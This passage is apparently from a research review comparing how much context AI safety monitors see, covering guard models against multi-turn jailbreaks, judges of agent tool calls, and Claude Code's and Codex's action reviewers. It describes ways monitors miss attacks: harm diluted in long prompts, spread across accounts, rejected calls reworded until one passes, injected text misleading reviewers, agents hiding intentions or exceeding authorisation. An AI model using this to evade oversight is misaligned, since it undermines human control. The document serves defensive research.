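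Inserting unrelated, harmless requests into about half of the gaps between harmful ones had little effect on Gemma's on-time rates, which changed by −5 to +3 percentage points. However, these conversations are fairly short, and Gemma wrote the agent's side of all of them.

### Giving a guard model the whole conversation

Llama Guard's prompt can include a whole conversation, but the guard is instructed to judge the last message. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tried a small change to Llama Guard 3. They gave it the full conversation and still had it judge the last message, but told it to consider where the user's requests were heading and to call a harmless-looking message unsafe if the conversation was moving toward harm. The guard ran after every reply from the protected model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and the system replaced flagged replies with a refusal.

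Miah and colleagues' guard, which reads the conversation history, reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attack methods from 74.9% to 55.1%. Success fell from 80.8% to 25.8% for one escalation method, but only from 90.8% to 89.2% for a method that plans each conversation in advance. Miah and colleagues did not test the guard on the last message alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the history.

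Their own defence, TRACE, trains the protected model to assess the conversation before each reply:

1. It lists any signs of manipulation, from a set of eleven.
2. It makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and for a harmful one, and scores each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives an overall risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers fully, answers within limits or declines, depending on that score.

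TRACE reduced average attack success to 14.5%. It and the adapted guard have the same conversation available, so TRACE's advantage comes from its training and reasoning rather than from a wider view. Some of that advantage comes from having trained on five of the seven attack methods. On one of the other two, attack success was 20.0% with TRACE and 25.8% with the adapted guard, and on the other it was 19.2% and 36.5%. These gaps are much smaller than the average gap across all seven methods.

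TRACE also fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, about the same as the unprotected model. But those were single prompts, so the figure is weak evidence of how TRACE handles long harmless conversations on such subjects. The extra reasoning averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack.

TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh. A monitor that has to act early therefore has much less evidence.

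### Predicting an attack from its early turns

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested how much an attack's early turns reveal about whether it will succeed. They ran 7,525 escalation attacks against four models and turned each message into a vector, making each conversation a path through space. From each path they computed features such as its total length and the timing of sudden jumps. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict success from these features.

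The classifier's AUROC was 0.991 at first, but it relied mostly on the number of turns. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. Ozmen and Majumdar removed this difference by using only the first six turns of conversations that had at least six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks, and the AUROC fell to about 0.70.

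They estimated how much of the original result was due to length by assuming that scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. In that case

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a *d* of 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for about 95% of the total. Any study that compares conversations of different lengths could make the same mistake.

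On the six-turn conversations, Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.575, a recall of 0.242 and a precision of 0.425. The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.697, a recall of 0.721 and a precision of 0.318. The difference in recall exaggerates the logistic regression's advantage because, at these rates, it flagged about half of all conversations, including roughly 43% of the failed attacks, while Llama Guard flagged about 9% of them. The AUROC comparison is fairer because it doesn't depend on either model's threshold.

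Ozmen and Majumdar then removed turns from the end. With four turns left, Llama Guard's AUROC was 0.494, no better than guessing, and its recall was 0.088. The logistic regression still had an AUROC of 0.648 with four turns and 0.609 with two. Its precision with two turns was 0.307, compared with 0.219 for flagging at random.

However, every conversation in this experiment was an attack. The task was to tell successful attacks from failed ones, so if Llama Guard flagged a failed attack as unsafe, that counted as a false positive. The logistic regression had also trained on the same attack method, and Llama Guard had not. The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that a guard looking for harmful content has little to find before the content appears. It doesn't show that the path of a conversation can separate attackers from ordinary users.

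### Compressing the conversation

Another way to reduce the compute needed to process a full history is to shorten it. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trains guard models on conversations compressed from many turns to one. The compression keeps all the user's messages, in order, and drops the assistant's replies. It formats the messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python-like code.

This cut the input for Qwen3Guard from 3,231 to 173 tokens per conversation. For training on 779 conversations, Kim reports a 93-fold reduction, from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000. Only part of that reduction comes from compression, because the comparison method also uses tokens to generate assistant replies and trains on every partial conversation (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) instead of once on the whole. If it trained once on each full conversation and generated no replies, the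 saving would be closer to ninefold, by a rough calculation from the same figures.

The effect on recall depended heavily on the guard model and the layout. The table shows averages over three training runs on SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn attacks.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
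| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

There are reasons to be cautious about the headline result, Qwen3Guard's 93.8% recall. Changing bullets to numbers lowered the same model's recall by 60 percentage points, although the messages were identical. SafeDialBench also contains no harmless conversations, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Kim reports false positive rates only for LlamaGuard, on a smaller set with 93 harmless conversations, where the rates were 1.1% to 2.2%. Without a false positive rate for Qwen3Guard, it isn't clear how much better the compressed version is.

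Dropping the replies also makes a conversation in which the model refuses every request look the same to the monitor as one in which it complies with all of them. In an escalation attack, the user may refer to something the model wrote, and that reference makes no sense without the reply.

Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor could detect decomposition attacks almost as well without the agent's messages. A monitor that read only user messages and tool outputs had an AUROC of 0.945 and a recall of 94%. But other researchers had written the user messages in advance, so the messages did not depend on the agent's replies. An attacker who adapts to each reply would probably be harder to catch without the agent's messages.

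### Why long inputs hide harm

Length can hurt accuracy even when the monitor receives the full text. Kramár and colleagues tested this for cyberattack requests to Gemini by hiding short harmful requests in prompts filled with whole code repositories. Harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested synthetic conversations that escalate over several turns.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
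|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

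The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and the other 899,900 each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost exactly what a harmless prompt would get. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole text, so a very long prompt can dilute the signal.

Kramár and colleagues fixed this by computing a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and using the highest. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

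Taking the highest score has a cost of its own, because longer text offers more chances for a false alarm. Two probes that relied on single highest-scoring tokens flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless prompts. The same problem affects any monitor that checks every turn and acts on one flag. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless conversation of *n* turns with probability

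1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Errors on neighbouring turns tend to occur together, so the real figure is probably lower, but a threshold set on single messages will still flag too many long conversations.

Language models differed widely as monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well on long prompts as on short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. A developer who wants a cheap monitor to read full conversations should test it on conversations of that length.

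The ten-token probe, which fixed the length problem, missed 3% of the long attacks but 26% of the escalating conversations. Flash missed 13.5% of the escalating conversations, but it flagged about 20% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11.5% for the probe.

### Carrying suspicion forward

A monitor that keeps a running record can detect small signs that add up. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Giving monitors more history did not stop the agent, but a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

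Results for compact records are mixed, though. Miah and colleagues tested a defence that represents the conversation as a point in a learned space and blocks turns it predicts will move that point into an unsafe region. It cut one attack method's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5%, but another's only from 98.3% to 87.4%. None of these experiments compares a sliding window or a running summary with the full history on the same conversations, so the main argument for using either is that it costs less to run.

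Records have a clearer advantage when an attacker uses several accounts, because no single conversation contains the whole task. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack for testing. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all decomposition attacks contained in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts.

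Their defence keeps a record across all users:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request together with its conversation.
2. The system converts the conversation into a vector and assigns it to the nearest group of similar conversations, or starts a new group.
3. Each group stores its most suspicious members and their scores.
4. If the new request looks suspicious enough, or the group's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

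Comparing a request with group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation, and few requests reach the last step. In simulated traffic, the system caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. After two months of attempts to break the system, Brown and colleagues found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse similar prompts on different accounts.

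This record also omits information, because it stores only conversations that looked at least slightly suspicious. An attacker whose every step looks completely ordinary may leave nothing in it. The advantage over the ordinary monitor also shrank as Brown and colleagues added more harmless traffic, and their largest simulations had only about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, far fewer than a real service has.

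## Choosing which parts of an agent's record to show

An agent leaves a longer record than a chat does. Between the user's request and the next action there may be dozens of tool calls, the data they returned and the agent's reasoning. A monitor that must accept or reject each call before it runs could read any of this. Reading more usually makes the monitor more expensive to run, and some of the text may come from an attacker or from an agent that is hiding something. Caldwell and colleagues measured how much each part of the record helps a judge, using agents that test computer systems for security flaws.

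### Five views of one proposed call

In security testing, the client's request sets the limits, such as which machines the agent may touch and whether it may change anything on them. A call that crosses these limits is a scope violation, even if the same call would be fine in another job. Write *P* for a fixed policy that every task shares, *u* for the user's request, *a*ₖ for the call the agent proposes at step *k*, and *o*ᵢ for the output of an earlier call *a*ᵢ. Caldwell and colleagues compare five views:

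| View | Judge's input | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | (*P*, *a*ₖ) | The general rules and the proposed call |
| Request | (*P*, *u*, *a*ₖ) | The same, plus what the user asked for |
| Earlier calls | (*P*, *u*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ) | The same, plus every earlier call without its output |
| Summarised outputs | (*P*, *u*, *a*₁, σ(*o*₁), …, *a*ₖ₋₁, σ(*o*ₖ₋₁), *a*ₖ) | The same, plus a summary σ of each output, written by a separate copy of the judge model |
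| Full record | (*P*, *u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁, *o*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ) | Complete outputs instead of summaries, plus the agent's reasoning |

None of the five includes the agent's system prompt, so the value of that part needs other evidence.

In an example modelled on a real run, the user lets the agent read the helpdesk tickets that one analyst account can see, but forbids it from changing who owns a ticket. The agent discovers that a matching ticket is hidden from the account, then proposes a call to make the analyst its owner. A judge with the policy-only view sees a web request containing a ticket number and a name, but nothing that forbids reassigning the ticket.

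The test set has 100 recorded runs by agents built on five different models. The researchers designed the tasks so that the most direct way to reach the goal violates the client's limits. Five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, labelled each of the 4,897 calls after reading the full record up to that call. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls were violations. Eight judge models then gave a verdict on every call under every view.

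The experts sometimes disagreed. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each expert against the majority of the other four, the average F1 was 0.78, ranging from 0.63 to 0.89. A judge that reached 0.78 would therefore agree with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

### What the user's request adds

The eight judges had a median recall of 0.005 with the policy alone, and recall ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 with the request added. No other part of the record made nearly as much difference.

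The near-zero figure is partly a result of the policy's wording, though. The judge is supposed to deny a call that uses something "the instruction excludes", but a judge with the policy-only view can't see the instruction. According to the same message, every judge also gets a summary of the agent's earlier actions, which two of the five views leave out. A fixed policy with more rules of its own, such as a ban on deleting production databases, would presumably have caught something. But it still couldn't include limits that a client sets after the policy is written, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on the measurement.

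A monitor can do very well without seeing the user's request when the danger is visible in the tool call. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this with 2,643 synthetic tool calls and rules such as "permanently deletes data" or "reads credential material". The monitors were mostly decision models, which return a probability for each question and write no text. They read one call and some technical details, such as the working directory.

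When each rule had a one-sentence definition, the model Jev 1.14 had a recall of 89.3% and raised at least one alarm on 77 of 252 harmless calls. When the rules also included examples and counterexamples, its recall rose to 98.2% and it raised alarms on 12 of those calls. Seven models reached a recall of at least 98%.

These results probably overstate performance. Language models wrote and labelled the cases, and the labels follow the same detailed boundaries set out in the examples. Beno also works for the company that sells the policy engine. More importantly, the scores exclude labels that nobody could determine from the call alone. They show that the call is enough when it contains the answer. Beno does not establish how much the user's request would help when it doesn't.

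Even a view of one call can omit something important. When Beno showed models only the beginning of calls longer than 16 kilobytes, recall on those calls fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models. Ten models fell from 100% to exactly 65.2%. There were only 20 such calls, but the identical scores suggest that the models missed the same hazards because the cut had removed them, in which case a better model would have missed them too.

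### When more history helps

Once a judge has the request, adding more of the record has mixed effects. The table shows recall for four of Caldwell and colleagues' judges, with precision in brackets.

| View | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.016 (0.545) | 0.005 (0.400) | 0.249 (0.591) |
| Request | 0.788 (0.403) | 0.942 (0.386) | 0.808 (0.420) | 0.865 (0.349) |
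| Earlier calls | 0.872 (0.501) | 0.860 (0.446) | 0.428 (0.583) | 0.761 (0.284) |
| Summarised outputs | 0.863 (0.507) | 0.855 (0.445) | 0.403 (0.592) | 0.690 (0.263) |
| Full record | 0.862 (0.529) | 0.841 (0.461) | 0.436 (0.582) | 0.630 (0.256) |

Earlier calls helped GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on both measures. They made Claude Sonnet 4.6 miss more than half of the violations, although its flags were more often correct. GPT-5.4-mini got worse on both measures with every addition. Recall also fell for three judges not included in the table when they received the earlier calls.

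Sonnet's recall seems to drop mostly because it flags calls less readily. The published rates imply that it flagged about 9% of the harmless calls with the request alone and 2.5% with the earlier calls. Perhaps a call seems more reasonable as the next step of an investigation than in isolation. If Sonnet gave a score, a developer could lower the threshold and recover some of the lost recall, but the judges in this experiment answered only allow or deny. A new threshold could not easily fix GPT-5.4-mini, because its recall and precision both fall.

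The best view in these results depended on the judge model. Sonnet, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had their highest F1 when shown only the request, while GLM-5.2 and Opus had theirs when shown the full record. A developer who changes the judge model should therefore test again which view works best. GLM-5.2's F1 of 0.656 was the highest of any judge, but well below the experts' 0.78.

Caldwell and colleagues recommend two settings:

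- *For limited budgets:* GLM-5.2 with the request and earlier calls. It has a recall of 87% and a precision of 50%, and costs $3.22 per thousand calls.
- *For high stakes:* Claude Opus 4.8 with the request only. It has a recall of 94% and a precision of 39%, and costs $4.20 per thousand calls.

On this test set, the Opus setting catches about 26 more violations than the GLM setting but raises roughly 240 more false alarms. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on who has to handle the alarms. Both differences will change with the share of calls that are violations.

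Giving GLM-5.2 the full record raised the cost to $6.01 per thousand calls but improved its F1 by only 0.02. Summaries saved little, since a model has to read each output once to summarise it. For one judge, Qwen3.6-35B, they cost more than the full record. Opus cost more with the narrowest view, the policy alone ($6.79 per thousand calls), than with the request added. The costs include the judge's output, so the difference may be because Opus reasoned for longer when it had no request to compare the call with.

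Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination of judge and view once. One run is enough to take Sonnet's drop in recall seriously, but GLM-5.2's F1 scores for the three widest views (0.637, 0.639 and 0.656) could easily come out in a different order in another run.

The experiment also did not test whether text planted in a tool output, or an agent's own reasoning, can persuade a judge to approve a violation. The last two views show the judge more of this text, so they may work less well against an attacker than the table suggests. The request-only view has a different weakness. It doesn't show the judge earlier calls, so an agent can keep rewording a rejected call until one version passes. The experiment doesn't measure this either, because the judges read recorded runs in which no agent could react to a rejection.

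Some designs show the judge only selected parts of the history. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a judge that receives the user's request and the proposed call. The judge can also receive a label identifying the source of each argument as the user, a named tool or the model itself, with a supporting excerpt of up to 400 characters. In the email session, such a judge could learn that the outside address came from the web page without reading the whole page.

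Some guard models can't read an agent's full record. ShieldGemma, for example, accepts only 8,192 tokens. *AgentDoG* therefore gave these models one exchange at a time and counted a whole run as unsafe if they flagged any exchange. This gave them less context and more chances to raise a false alarm, and any comparison with the scores of models that read the full record has to account for both.

### Rules the request leaves out

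In the security tests, the user stated the limits, but often nobody does. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs on a shared system. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

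Yang and colleagues collected actions from three coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and had nine models judge the same 143 forbidden and 84 permitted actions. The basic view contained the request, all earlier calls without their outputs, and the proposed call. The researchers then added the outputs, and finally the target's current attributes, such as its owner. They tested these views with the original requests and again after adding a sentence that states the missing rule, for example that the agent may delete only files in a certain environment that belong to a certain person and project.

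| What the monitor reads | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Forbidden actions missed, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and calls | 58% | 9% |
| Plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| Plus attributes of the target | 59% | 1% |

When the monitor was not shown the rule against an action, giving it more information did not reduce the misses. Someone else's ownership of a file is no reason to block its deletion unless there is a rule about ownership. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, so it is hard to blame the monitor for those misses.

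Stating a rule may also fail to help if the monitor can't see the facts it needs to apply it. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. When the models saw the rule but no outputs, they missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, about as many as without the rule. They missed only 4% when they saw both. A developer who tests the two changes separately could wrongly conclude that showing outputs doesn't help.

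With the basic view, stating the rule also reduced the share of permitted actions that the monitors blocked, from 25% to 9%. However, Yang and colleagues wrote the rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, which real instructions often aren't. The experiment also had no attackers. When the three agents received the rules and repeated the tasks, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Telling an honest agent the rule may therefore be enough. The monitor also needs the rule in case the agent ignores it or follows an injected instruction.

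A company would normally put lasting rules of this kind in the system prompt. In the email session, the system prompt allows mail only to people the user has named, and a monitor can't enforce that rule without reading it. No one seems to have published a test of a guard model on the same conversations with and without the operator's system prompt. Yang and colleagues' result is the closest evidence that including the system prompt would help, although they added the rules to the user's request.

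*SudoBench* (2026) tests agents rather than monitors, but it shows the same need for information about permissions. Each pair of tasks contains one request the agent should carry out and one it should refuse. Without knowing who has which permissions, the agent can't tell the two apart. Models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They got both right in 5.8% of pairs and both wrong in a similar share, 4.6%, so the correct answers look like luck, as Mohammadi's argument about identical views predicts.

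Listing the agent's granted permissions raised the success rate from 4.9% to 51.8% on tasks in which somebody tries to misuse those permissions. But on another group of tasks, where the models also saw labels for the source of each text, 6 of 10 models did worse with the list than without it. The models misread the list and so more often claimed that a permission was missing.

A monitor may also fail to apply a rule it has been shown. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, some general and some specialised in safety. The judges could learn from new information, but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their built-in assumptions. Guard models learn a fixed list of unsafe categories, so a developer who adds a system prompt should check that it changes the verdicts as intended.

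### Facts about the environment

Whether an action is safe can also depend on facts that no message contains. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, wrote 24 situations in which waiting is normally right but new readings make it harmful. In one, a process on a file server is writing a lot of data at the time of a scheduled compression job, so the agent should log this and wait for a person to review it. When a monitor then shows the process overwriting thousands of files with scrambled data, as ransomware does, the agent should stop the process immediately.

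They gave four guardrails the harmful choice (waiting) and the correct choice (intervening) after the new readings had come in.

| Guardrail | What it read | Harmful choices caught | Correct choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | The action | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | The action | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Judge with a fixed policy | The action | 0 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Judge with the state of the world | The action and the situation | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

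The judge followed a fixed policy of preferring the least disruptive option, so it approved the waiting and blocked six of the necessary interventions. The same model caught everything when it could read the situation. The first three guardrails each caught between three and six of the six openly destructive commands, so they weren't approving everything.

The zeros are no surprise, because the same action is right before the new readings arrive and harmful afterwards. Choi and Kwon call the perfect score an upper bound, because the judge received exactly the facts that decide each case. They did not test whether this judge would allow the agent to wait when waiting was right, so a judge that rejected all waiting and approved all interventions would also have scored perfectly. The result shows that facts about the environment can be indispensable, but 24 situations written for this purpose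 don't show how often they are.

Showing a model the facts doesn't guarantee that it will act on them. In a larger experiment, Choi and Kwon had 12 models choose actions in 351 ethical dilemmas, before and after an update that reversed the right answer. Models that were right at first kept their old answer after the update 32.4% of the time. In a follow-up, three of the models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of 320 such cases, even though they had chosen the harmful action.

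How a prompt describes the facts matters too. Seven models stuck with the old answer more often when the system prompt called the update unverified, with the overall rate rising from 25.0% to 44.4%. These models were choosing actions, not monitoring them, but a judge may well respond the same way. Marking tool outputs as untrusted to protect the judge from injections may also make it discount a true sensor reading.

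The developer still has to decide which facts to give the monitor. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, gives its monitor the user's task, the planned actions and a screenshot or text description of the screen. That wouldn't be enough to judge a command whose effect depends on a script the monitor can't see. For example, a standard command for cleaning up a project may delete only temporary files when run in one folder but delete the source code when run in another.

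Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, solve this by running the command before the monitor decides. Their system, Caper, works in this order:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment without network access in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records what happens.
3. It writes a short report of the important effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and reads of passwords.
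4. A language model reads the report along with the conversation and the command, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the monitor read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
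|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

When the monitor wasn't shown a command's effects, a longer view made it stricter but not much better at telling the safe and harmful versions apart. Predicted effects, which the same model wrote after reading the command and the files it refers to, reduced harm but not false alarms. When the tool was a compiled program that the model couldn't read, the monitor blocked every safe version. Observed effects almost eliminated the false alarms.

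The apparent advantage of leaving out the conversation in the last two rows is probably an effect of the test. The hidden damage never touches a file that the user's request names or produces, so the monitor can recognise it without seeing the request. In real work, a user may ask for a file to be deleted, and only the request distinguishes that from an accidental deletion.

The report has a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record of system activity. In another set of tests, a task cost $0.019 with Caper, $0.017 when the same model judged commands without the report, and $0.006 with no monitor. Caper added about half a second to each command it allowed. However, it can undo only what happens inside the container, so it can't safely try out sending an email or changing a remote database. A malicious tool might also detect the test environment and act harmlessly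 there, or put text in its output that the report carries to the monitor. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in these ways.

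## What two deployed reviewers of agent actions see

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are coding agents that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, both used to ask the user before doing anything risky. Users tend to approve these requests out of habit. They accept 93% of Claude Code's, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some users turn the requests off altogether. Both companies now offer a mode in which a second model, rather than the user, approves or rejects risky actions.

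Both reviewers decide whether a proposed action should run. Anthropic's classifier, part of "auto mode", doesn't get the agent's messages or the data its tools return. OpenAI's Auto-review gets both.

### Which actions get a review

Neither product reviews every action. In auto mode, fixed rules allow file reads, searches and most edits inside the project folder. Developers can check those edits later in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends broad permissions the user granted earlier, such as one for all Python commands, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier.

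Codex runs its agent in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Auto-review starts only when the agent asks to do something the sandbox doesn't allow. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The reviewer therefore never sees harmful actions that the sandbox permits, such as ruining a file in the project folder.

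The table compares the two views, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describe them.

| Part of the record | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | All except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones |
| Facts gathered for the review | The state of the code repository, before some destructive commands | Occasional read-only checks by the reviewer |

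Auto mode's classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the file where developers write standing instructions for the agent. If the file prohibits force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code, both the agent and the classifier get that rule. This is valuable because Yang and colleagues' monitors missed most forbidden actions when nobody gave them the rule.

### Leaving out the agent's words

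Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent's justifications can't lead to a bad decision. An agent trying to finish a task may write that the user implicitly approved a deletion, or that the files are its own. Anthropic also removes the short descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls, leaving only the part of each call that the computer will execute.

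Prompt injections usually arrive through tool outputs, so removing those outputs from the classifier's input protects it from planted instructions. The classifier can often catch a harmful action without them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a certain web address, and the agent does so. The classifier's input leaves out the file but includes the call, which sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned. The classifier can block the call on that basis alone.

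The drawback is that the classifier can't see where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster, the agent may look up the running jobs and propose cancelling job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID or made it up. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, monitors with a similar view missed most of the forbidden cancellations.

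Auto mode handles this conservatively by treating whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. The classifier should therefore block the cancellation even if the agent found the right job. The same rule would block the outside email in the earlier example, even if the address came from a genuine contact list.

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason and the agent tries another way, so a false alarm does less harm than if it stopped the session. Sometimes the agent can supply the missing information. For example, the classifier blocks certain deletions when the command names the target only through a variable whose value the classifier can't see. The agent can then try again with the full path. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

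Anthropic tested two other views before settling on this one:

- *Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs* made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.
- *Showing only the tool calls* gave the fewest misses, but the classifier blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

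Anthropic doesn't publish figures for either comparison, and its test set of overeager actions is small. It also added the messages and outputs at the same time, so it isn't clear which of them hurt performance. In ScopeJudge, adding outputs and reasoning to the earlier calls barely changed the recall of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that auto mode's classifier originally used. Anthropic's result is a reason to test a narrow view, but it doesn't establish that a narrow view is generally better.

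Stripping also doesn't remove all text that an attacker might control. Such text can still reach the classifier through the arguments of the agent's calls, and possibly through the project's CLAUDE.md. The classifier reads that file even though it can come with a downloaded repository. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier read its own settings from files in the project folder, because a downloaded repository could then add permissions for itself.

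A classifier that reads user messages can apply the instructions in them only while they stay in the transcript. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier rereads that instruction at each check. But in a long session, Claude Code condenses older messages to save space and may drop the instruction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must never do.

### Showing the agent's words as evidence

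OpenAI relies more on separating the agent that does the task from the model that approves its actions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval step as another obstacle. They argue that a separate model that only decides whether to approve an action doesn't have to complete the task, so it can read the agent's visible messages and still judge the action independently.

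This view can show where a value came from. If the transcript includes the job query, the reviewer can check that the agent took the value from the results and that the job belongs to the user. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, which could settle cases the transcript leaves open, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does so.

The reviewer has to read text that may contain an injection. Codex's code, which calls the reviewer "guardian", is open source, so some of the precautions are public. *Add guardian follow-up reminder (#15262)* shows a prompt that tells the reviewer to treat the transcript, the tool results and the proposed action as untrusted evidence, not as instructions. Charley Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)* (2026) made the software pass on the sandbox's actual reason for a retry instead of the agent's own justification.

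These precautions still depend on the reviewer following its instructions. During red-teaming, in which people and AI systems deliberately attacked the product, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. They don't report whether tool outputs, the agent's messages or something else misled it.

A fuller view also needs more space. The first version of the reviewer, described in *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, received a limited amount of recent history and tool results. The software shortened long entries and marked the cuts, so the reviewer could tell something was missing. If a review failed or took too long, the action did not run.

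Neither reviewer reads the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review therefore does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model can make a harmful request look harmless. They recommend a separate monitor for the reasoning, and Anthropic likewise describes reasoning monitors as a complement to auto mode. Each kind of monitor can catch misbehavior the other misses, because an agent's action can look harmless when its reasoning does not, and vice versa.

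### Why the published results are not comparable

Each company published an evaluation at about the time its product launched. The table puts them side by side.

| Measure | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Real overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 | Not reported |
| Synthetic overeager actions caught | Not reported | 90.3% |
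| Synthetic data theft caught | 94.3% of 1,000 | Not reported separately |
| Synthetic prompt injections caught | Not reported | 99.3% |

Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the runs in MonitoringBench, a harder test set. They don't give sample sizes for any of their figures.

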